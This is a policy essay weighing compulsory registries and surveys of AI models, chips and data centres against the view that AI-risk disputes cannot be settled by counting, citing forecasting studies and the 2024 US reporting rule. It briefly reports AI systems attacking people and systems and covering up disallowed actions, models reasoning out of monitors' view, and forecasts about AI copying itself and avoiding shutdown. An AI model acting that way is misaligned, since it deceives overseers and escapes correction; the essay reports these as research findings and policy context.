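Hadfield and colleagues proposed that governments register every model near or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office, perhaps in the US Department of Commerce. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. Officials would use the register to enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. Running it would also give them the expertise to judge whether AI needed stricter rules, such as licensing.

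*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, sets this out in more detail. Developers would register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year. They would also report the computing power used in training, their security measures and any test results, and fines for failing to comply would be a percentage of turnover. The paper's comparison with company registration explains what such a registry is for. A company that registers names someone who can receive legal papers on its behalf, so other people can take it to court. European chemical rules similarly require anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year to register it.

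The register could come close to a full census of models on sale, because there are few frontier developers and their customers would have a legal reason to check it. Hadfield and colleagues expect even the gaps to be informative, since a developer who avoids such a light requirement may deserve a closer look.

The register's weak point is unreleased models, because McKernon and colleagues require registration only before public deployment. A company could use a model internally for a year without registering it. Sastry and colleagues warn that such models may pose greater risks than released ones, because they may have easier access to private code and even to their own parameters. Some gaps would be acceptable in a register meant to show officials how fast AI is advancing, and McKernon and colleagues would let developers maintain entries for only the most capable models in each family.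 But officials would need entries for internal models too if they wanted to know whether any dangerous model existed.

### Declarations as the first step of a treaty

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, suggests that a reliable way to check developers' claims would give countries a common source of facts about AI and lower tensions between them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to go much further and halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors to approve any above 10^22. Within 120 days, each country would give a central technical body a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. It would list their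 locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, with updates at least every 90 days. Inspectors would use the register to identify which sites to monitor and which small clusters to move into larger, monitored facilities.

Arms control offers precedents for counting first. The naval powers listed their largest warships and the tonnage of each for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements, and seven of them include a register of chip locations.

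They also give what may be the best reason to count *first* rather than later. Once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Until then, every chip sold without tracking adds to the stock they may have to search for. That stock is already large. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had identified the sites of only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers could presumably do much better.

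*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips, because secret data centres look hard to detect.

The draft treaty's timetable suggests that a full register would be late. Countries would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would not finish finding those between 16 and 100 until the second year, long after the 120-day deadline for registering them. Since a few large sites hold most of the chips, the register would cover most of the computing power long before it covered most of the clusters.

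### Export controls and electricity bills

The ChinaTalk article argues that without a credible figure for China's computing power, judgements about whether American export controls work "can only be based on hunches". It calls for cloud companies to tell the US government which of their customers are Chinese. When asked for the article, none of the four largest American providers would say what share of their computing power served companies based in China.

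The article's own result weakens the complaint somewhat. One estimate was based on a count of the chips China could have obtained, and a separate one was inferred from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 90% interval for the first was 1.8 to 4.8 million, or between 9% and 24% of a world total of about 20 million. This is precise enough for a government that wants to know whether China still lacks access to most of the world's AI chips.

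The estimate of smuggled chips is not precise enough to show whether enforcement is working, because its 90% interval runs from about 190,000 to 1.3 million. Even with an exact total, investigators would need records of individual sales to know which reseller to visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes between verifying where chips are, who is using them and what they are used for. A census of chips would settle only where they are.

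US senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have argued for counting data centres for a reason unrelated to AI risk. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they asked the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, to make data centres report every year. Power companies rely on the data centres' own forecasts when deciding whether to build infrastructure, and often pass the cost on to households. Seven technology companies had also just pledged to pay for the power supply they need, and the senators wanted a way to check whether the companies complied. They asked for each site's hourly and peak consumption, the prices it pays, and the cost of any grid upgrades it requires, and recommended publishing the results.

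The EIA was already running pilot surveys in three regions. These were voluntary, and a company had to report on only one of its data centres, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release from Senator Warren's office. It is hard to estimate a total reliably if companies can choose whether to answer and which site to describe. The agency agreed to plan a compulsory survey, and in November it proposed one for every data centre of 1 MW or more, as Voltgrid News reported in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

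The senators could meet some of their aims without a census. A good random sample would be enough to forecast national electricity demand. Checking the pledge requires a complete list of sites, but only for the seven companies that signed it. A state regulator deciding who should pay for a new power line needs figures for the sites that use it.

A full survey would be a useful by-product for people worried about AI risk. The senators asked for the power used by AI servers to be reported separately from that used by ordinary cloud computing, which would help show where the large AI sites are. Congress could support the survey without taking a view on how dangerous AI is.

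### How complete the list has to be

The treaty is the most demanding case, since a single hidden site could be enough to break it. The smallest site that matters depends on the treaty's limit on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at about half its maximum 8-bit speed, or roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Dividing the limit by this figure gives the size, in H100s, of the smallest cluster that could exceed it within a year.

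| Limit on a training run | Smallest cluster that could exceed it in a year | Chance of finding such a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 32 H100-equivalents | poor |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 320 | doubtful |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 3,200 | fair |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 32,000 | good |

The last column is a rough reading of what Scher and colleagues say about detection. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think satellites find sites reliably only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could therefore probably complete the list a government would need for a limit of 10^27, but it may be impossible to complete the list needed for 10^24.

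The figures may also be optimistic. A cheat could spread a training run over several small sites, if the technology for doing so improves. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, so any limit would probably have to come down over time. It would then cover smaller clusters, which would be harder to find.

This is a problem for counting before arguing about anything else. To choose a limit, governments need some view of how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows. Which sites belong on the list therefore depends partly on the argument about danger. Governments could still begin with the largest sites, as the asteroid survey began with the largest asteroids. Sites above about 32,000 H100-equivalents belong on the list under all four limits.

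## The case that the deciding questions cannot be counted

Two governments could agree on every site on that list and still disagree about whether to limit training there, because one expects the resulting systems to stay under human control and the other doesn't. People who doubt the value of counting first think most disagreement about AI risk is like this. In their view, risk estimates depend mainly on whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, how fast AI research speeds itself up, and how institutions respond, none of which can be determined from a list of chips, sites or models.

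### Good behaviour in new situations

Developers train their models to be honest, to refuse dangerous requests and to accept correction. This is part of alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Training can only cover situations the developers thought of or could simulate, so a lot depends on whether the good behaviour generalizes, or carries over, to situations unlike those in training.

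Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic studies the internal workings of its model, Claude. Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A chip census is possible because the chips already exist, whereas the situations a model will face mostly don't exist yet, and there are too many to list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different 20-word requests, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

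A random sample can describe a population too large to list. If a model behaves well in n randomly chosen situations, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of the whole population. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is about 3 in 10,000. But this holds only if the tests come from the same population as the situations that matter. The most worrying situations are ones in which a model has more power than any model has had before, or good reason to think that nobody is checking. Testers can't randomly sample those situations because they haven't arisen yet.

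Good results from today's models therefore reassure some researchers only a little. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. A complete survey that found good results for every model in use would not reduce that worry.

Known kinds of failure are easier to count than unknown ones. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It found fixes that improved the scores for all ten without reducing the models' other abilities. Anthropic nonetheless calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously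 challenging". Good scores on all ten tests don't rule out kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

It is also getting harder to see how models reach their decisions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models with identical entries in a register could behave well for different reasons, and those reasons affect what each would do in an unfamiliar situation. A register could also list incidents in which a model misbehaved, but investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

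### Faster research and uncertain institutions

A chip count measures only one input to AI research. If AI systems come to do most of the research themselves, its pace will also depend on how much progress each extra unit of research produces.

Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and AI systems do all the work of making AI software more efficient. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the amount of research they do each day. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, and progress slows down. Both futures start from the same number of chips. Researchers have to estimate r from past progress and experiments, and its value could change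 as the easy improvements run out.

A researcher could list every AI law in force and every regulator's budget, but the list wouldn't show what a government will do after the first major disaster caused by AI. People who expect a strong response can estimate a much lower risk than others looking at the same technology.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) provide some of the best evidence on what divides people about AI risk. For the first, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to read, debate online and argue on video calls. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. The other eleven were AI experts concerned about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and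 the median concerned participant 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

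The groups also gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future (2450 for the sceptics, 2045 for the concerned), whether AI systems would develop goals that led to extinction, and how well society would respond.

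Participants and staff then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. They proposed about 250 ideas, and FRI collected forecasts on the 33 most promising that would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event it asked about was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

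FRI scored the questions by what it calls value of information. This is not decision value but the mutual information between the crux and the catastrophe:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + (1 − P(C)) × H(P(U given not C))].

Here U is the catastrophe, C is the event in the crux, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of someone who gives an event probability p. Dividing the result by H(P(U)) expresses it as a share of the maximum, where 100% means the answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

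Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If AI gains that ability by then, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and otherwise they would lower it to 15.7%. The question scores only 2.1% of the maximum, even though these changes look substantial. The median participant's own best question scored 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

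A second measure, value of discrimination, shows how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they both knew the answer to a question. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The numbers for the median pair were as follows:

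| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The pair's combined forecasts gave a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. FRI concluded that learning the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. It measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converted the result to points; averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a fall of about 1.0. The two would move closer together only if evaluators found nothing and the concerned participant became slightly less worried, while a positive finding would leave them further apart.

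A consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, so a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1%. FRI adds that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement, because if one existed, the two sides would already disagree less.

That is too strong as a general rule, as another example from the study shows. Alice sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and Bob a 40% chance. They agree that catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether that growth will happen would remove 99% of their disagreement. Two people who disagree about the size of a hidden chip stock could be in the same position, and a count would then resolve most of their disagreement. FRI found no question that would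 resolve as much of the disagreement between its two groups.

Participants often disagreed about whether an answer should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. FRI asked about world output growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which statisticians could measure fairly easily. Ten said that this would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

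Disasters were just as ambiguous. After about an hour's thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 17% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and at 23% if it didn't. On a similar question that participants spent only ten minutes on, the median risk if such disasters happened was 37%. In a comment on the second study, the Forecasting Research Institute explained the lower figure mainly by the chance that such events would shock governments and AI companies into taking the danger seriously. Even an accurate death toll wouldn't show whether they had responded that way.

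### Seventy-five questions

In the second study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find better cruxes by asking experts directly. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described a series of events that would make extinction look more and more likely. The team turned these events into 75 precise questions.

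Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and then roughly 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. The team used the same mutual-information measure to compare 13 of its questions with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

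The interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones, but they still averaged only about 1.2% of the maximum, compared with little more than 0.1% for the popular questions. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, since the team had chosen several of them because the same superforecasters had rated them highly in the one-minute round. The popular questions also weren't written to predict extinction.

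Both studies are small enough for one person to change the results. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum, but one forecaster's score for it was 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions. They also asked 11 experts for ratings, but only four to six rated each question. All eight superforecasters had taken part in the first study, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about what sceptics think.

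Few of the questions have resolved so far. Nearly all ask what will happen by 2030 or later, and until then those can only resolve "yes". One probably has, on whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, since AI systems have now solved several famous open ones. In 2023, the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. It was a surprise for both groups, but by their own forecasts it should hardly change their estimates of AI risk. The sceptics expected to put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group at 20% and 24%.

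*Conditional Trees* asked whether, after a costly incident, developers or experts would conclude that a leading company's AI had behaved deceptively, and this may be close to becoming another "yes". Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Whether these incidents count may depend on how costly they were.

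One forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament has resolved. The superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but it is unclear how much this should raise confidence in their estimates for 2100. FRI leaves the same question open for its 2030 forecasts.

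### Which cruxes a census could answer

The table sorts the leading cruxes from both studies by what it would take to answer them. *Roots of Disagreement* gives median scores for its two groups, "sceptics" and "concerned". *Conditional Trees* gives average scores for "superforecasters" and "experts", and a few strong opinions can raise an average a lot. Scores can therefore be compared within a study but not between the two.

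| Question | Share of maximum information | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Will revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, double every two years until 2030? | superforecasters 1.7%, experts 0.6% | a census of company accounts, repeated |
| By 2070, will spending on computing be high, alignment look very difficult and politicians pay too little attention? | experts 10.2%, superforecasters 0.5% | a census for the spending, time for the rest |
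| Will evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | concerned 1.4%, sceptics 0.9% | experiments |
| Will most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a theoretical solution by 2030? | concerned 1.5%, sceptics 0.01% | experiments and theory |
| Will experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be fairly cheap to make? | superforecasters 1.4%, experts 0.2% | experiments, in part |
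| Will there still be no AI by 2070 that is both generally capable and aligned? | experts 14.7%, superforecasters 0.4% | time, with experiments on the way |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030? | concerned 2.4%, sceptics 0% | time |
| Will major powers go to war by 2030? | concerned 2.0%, sceptics 0% | time |
| Will AI stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030? | superforecasters 3.6%, experts 1.3% | time |
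| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with a response that fails to reduce the risk? | superforecasters 6.3% | time |

Only the revenue question can be settled purely by counting, and a census taken today would settle it only for the years so far. It was still the superforecasters' third most informative question of the 23, just ahead of one about developers shutting down an AI that had sought power. A count can therefore change some people's estimates of extinction risk, but only slightly.

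The boundaries between the groups are not always clear. A compulsory incident register could reveal whether a developer had already shut down a power-seeking system without telling anyone. The question about evaluators needs a sharper definition before any experiment can answer it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what avoiding shutdown meant. It could mean only that an AI rents space from several cloud companies and starts a new copy whenever one is switched off, or that it breaks into secure private clusters, which is much harder.

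This evidence also has a gap, because neither study gave prominence to the number of hidden computing sites, the size of China's chip stock or the number of unreleased models. The closest rated question was a popular one about restrictions on computing power, which scored 0.13%. The interviewees could have suggested counts and seem mostly to have thought of other things, but they were looking for signs of extinction decades ahead. Someone looking for facts that would help enforce a treaty next year would probably have produced a different list.

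### Decisions that come sooner

A count can be worth funding even if it doesn't settle the probability of catastrophe. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the Forecasting Research Institute quotes a sceptical participant who compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die with a 25% chance. The participant wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" because both risks are much too high. If a government agreed, even a shift this large in its estimate would not change its policy.

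Suppose a sceptical adviser puts the risk at 0.12% and a concerned one at 20%, as the two groups did at the end of the study. They are considering a treaty that would cut the risk by a tenth if inspectors can find every large computing site, and do nothing otherwise. Both think inspectors have an even chance of finding them all, and both value avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. (All the numbers except the two risk estimates are invented.) A working treaty is worth $12 billion to the sceptic and $2 trillion to the concerned adviser. A survey could show beforehand whether inspectors would find all the sites.

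| Cost of the treaty | Sceptic without the survey | Value of the survey to the sceptic | Concerned adviser without the survey | Value of the survey to the concerned adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | signs | $0.5 billion | signs | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | refuses | nothing | signs | $50 billion |

If the treaty is cheap, both advisers would sign it even without the survey, so the survey saves them $1 billion in the half of cases where the treaty wouldn't work. They should pay the same amount for the survey even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, and neither has to learn anything about alignment.

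Many decisions that governments will soon face may be of this kind, and the two camps already disagree less on some of them. In a comment under *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, FRI's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and experts had so far been "relatively aligned" on the risks that AI poses in biology and cybersecurity. Some of that research is still private, and the chief executive was defending the institute's work.

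The doubters have a stronger case when the measure is expensive. At $100 billion, the sceptical adviser would refuse to sign even if inspectors could find every site, so the survey would not change that adviser's decision. The adviser would support a treaty at that price only after putting the risk of catastrophe above 1%, and evidence about how AI systems behave is the most likely to raise the estimate that far.

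## The case against compulsory reporting

The treaty example left out the survey's drawbacks. Opponents of compulsory reporting think these are greater than they look and the benefits smaller. Engineers and lawyers have to spend time filling in forms. The government gathers the industry's most valuable secrets in one place, along with the locations of its most important buildings, and may fail to protect them. Because a size threshold decides who reports, the survey misses small but dangerous models. Research groups already publish estimates of the world's chips and models, and these may be good enough for most decisions.

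The United States tested some of this in 2024, when it surveyed AI developers and then tried to make the reporting permanent.

### The American attempt

In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden told the Department of Commerce to require reports from anyone with a large computing cluster and from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the government wanted key information about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects.

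BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing such models, so it could not discover developers that officials had never heard of. The permanent rule that BIS proposed in September (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies that met certain thresholds to come forward themselves.

| What triggers a report | Threshold | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | more than 10^26 operations | above virtually every model in use in 2024 |
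| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Acquiring or owning a cluster | more than 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 Gbit/s | about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision |

A company above a threshold would have had to email BIS each quarter to report this, along with anything it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover training plans, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm for seven quarters that it was still below them before it could stop reporting.

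The first email alone would have given BIS a rough census of large American models and clusters. Most objections concern the questions that came after it. The list of required topics left out the location and computing power of clusters, although the order required both. MIRI (2024), the institute behind the draft treaty, supported the rule and asked BIS to add them.

BIS appears never to have published results from the January survey. It compelled answers under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. More than seven months after the survey, BIS still put the number of companies above the thresholds at "between zero and 15". It cited a list kept by Epoch AI, a private research group, to show that virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold. Officials may have known more than they could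 say, but the public learned almost nothing from the survey.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to revise or rescind the policies that stemmed from it (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). BIS seems to have neither finished the reporting rule nor formally withdrawn it. In February 2026 an automated tracker of federal rules still listed BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal, with no final version. The rule is also missing from Commerce's entries in the government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists the deregulatory actions agencies completed in fiscal year 2025.

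### Hours and forms

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours per quarterly report. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and reached the same conclusion. It said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand. Neither group offered its own estimate.

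Officials can badly underestimate how long a survey takes to complete. On the day BIS sent out its AI survey, the White House budget office approved an emergency survey of electricity use by 82 cryptocurrency mining companies, which run computers that compete to earn digital coins. The EIA, which ran the survey, estimated that the form would take 30 minutes. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February and said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The next day, a federal judge halted the survey and called the official estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading" in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024).

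Forty hours is 80 times the EIA's estimate. The table applies an error of that size to the AI rule, assuming $200 an hour.

| True burden | Hours per company per year | Hours for 15 companies | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As BIS estimated | 333 | 5,000 | $1 million |
| 10 times higher | 3,333 | 50,000 | $10 million |
| 80 times higher | 26,667 | 400,000 | $80 million |

Even the last row amounts to about 13 full-time staff per company, and any company that can pay for a 10^26 training run can afford that. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, was worried about start-ups, but BIS expected the thresholds to reach only "well-resourced technology companies". The objection therefore looks weak against the 2024 rule, but it is much stronger against a threshold as low as the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty, since some clusters of that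 size belong to organizations with no compliance staff.

SIIA also warned that BIS might collect more data than it could easily use. That is a reason to ask fewer questions, and possibly to ask them less often. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, while the Chamber wanted them once a year. MIRI thought anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. Each report was to cover plans for the next six months, so annual reports would leave half the year uncovered. Because plans change, MIRI also wanted companies to report unexpected large training runs promptly, for example within a week. Two reports a year with that addition would have met most of what both sides asked for.

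### Secrets and maps

Many AI companies guard even information about their environmental effects "like a trade secret", according to Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026). The rule asked for far more sensitive information, including how companies protected their models from theft. A thief who obtained those answers would know which defences to expect.

The trade groups mostly accepted that the government would see this material and argued about how to protect it. They asked BIS to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests and to find a safer way than email to receive them. SIIA said that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does little good if an attacker gets into the inbox, which holds both messages. It also noted recent breaches of government-held information. MIRI agreed that leaked cluster data would be "a large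 security liability" for data centres. It proposed tiers of confidentiality, where the highest would cover training methods and the locations of model parameters, and a middle tier would cover test results, which selected agencies could share.

A leak could easily cost more than the paperwork. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government's file has a 1% chance of leaking each year and that a leak would do $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is then $20 million a year, twenty times the cost of the hours that BIS estimated. Tiers and better software would reduce the chance of a leak but not to zero, so the objection still holds, and each sensitive question added to the form strengthens it.

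The worry that compulsory reporting would give attackers a map of sites is weaker. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so adding their addresses to a confidential list would give an attacker little new information. The risk is greater for sites that are smaller or deliberately discreet.

A pure count would need only an owner, a location and a size. Supporters of reporting often want much more. MIRI's list of suggested questions included recent breakthroughs in training efficiency and details of employees who had left. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for fuller test results and a confidential channel for workers, as well as a chip registry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies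 disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This information might be worth more than a count, for the reasons that doubters of counting give, but it is also what a rival would most like to steal.

Confidential filing can't settle an argument among people who aren't allowed to see the file. Advisers with security clearances could check how many large clusters exist, but outside researchers would still be guessing. BIS might have published only totals, but with so few companies involved, even totals can reveal a lot. If only two companies own clusters above the threshold, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

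### Models below the threshold

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government but called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk". A model trained with little computing power might be more dangerous than a larger one. MIRI largely conceded this. It estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, three years after the order, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4 × 10^24, and would not have to report it. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer on each question.

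The think tank wanted thresholds based on performance instead. These would be better for sorting finished models, but nobody can measure the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers know roughly how much computing power a run will use before it starts, so a rule that requires them to report their plans has to rely on something like computing power. SIIA, commenting on the January questionnaire, also called its performance benchmarks imperfect and open to gaming.

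MIRI's answer was to keep the computing threshold, as the best measure available, and update it regularly. If algorithms keep improving, the threshold would have to be lowered, which would bring in more companies and revive the objection about burden. Raising it would have the opposite effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require yearly environmental reports only from AI data centres above 50 MW, enough to power about 40,000 H100s, not counting cooling and networking. A list with this cut-off would cost little to compile, but would be useless for a treaty with a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

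The 2024 thresholds for models and clusters also left a gap. Ten thousand H100s are a fifth of the cluster threshold, yet at 40% of their top speed they could finish a 10^26 run in about 145 days. An American company would have had to report that run. A foreign company renting the same chips from abroad would apparently have reported nothing, because the rule covered only people and companies with a legal or physical presence in the United States. The cluster's owner would have had nothing to report either. For this reason, MIRI wanted cloud companies to identify customers below the threshold.

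The Center for Data Innovation also complained that open-source projects, with many informal contributors, can't easily say who owns a model. But only a training run above 10^26 operations would have triggered a report, and volunteers modifying a released model would rarely come near that threshold.

A size threshold works for listing large models or large clusters, but not for listing dangerous ones. It fails more badly the further below the frontier the danger starts.

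### Estimates that already exist

Suppose the government in the earlier chip example can get the imperfect survey, worth 45, free from a private research group. Perfect information was worth 70, so a compulsory count would now add at most 25. If the count costs more than that, the government should rely on the private survey.

This objection is strong for totals. BIS itself relied on Epoch AI's list of models, and ChinaTalk's two estimates of China's computing power agreed. But private groups are much worse at locating chips, and they can hardly know what a company plans to train in six months or what its unpublished tests found.

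Rough estimates can also be too imprecise for some uses. Before the cryptocurrency survey, the EIA estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity. For comparison, Utah used about 0.8% and Washington State 2.3% (Rowe 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). A range that wide may be enough to show that an industry deserves attention, but a power company would need a more precise estimate.

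Governments can also ask companies to answer questions voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House's cyber office sent companies 11 questions about AI and cybersecurity, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Asking costs little and avoids a legal fight, but a company with something to hide can decline.

### Reporting that stops

A further objection is that compulsory reporting may not last long enough to be worth setting up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14110 was in force for only fifteen months. BIS got one round of answers. In the earlier example of a fast-changing chip stock, stopping after the first of five annual surveys would lose nearly three-quarters of their combined value.

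The legal basis was also open to dispute. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that critics thought the order misused the Defense Production Act, whose purpose is to secure critical supplies for national defence. BIS argued that the act allows it to study whether industry can support that defence, and that the armed forces will depend on AI. This seems a reasonable basis for counting clusters, but a less obvious one for asking about self-replicating models. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a reporting law, which would also be harder for the next president to cancel than an order.

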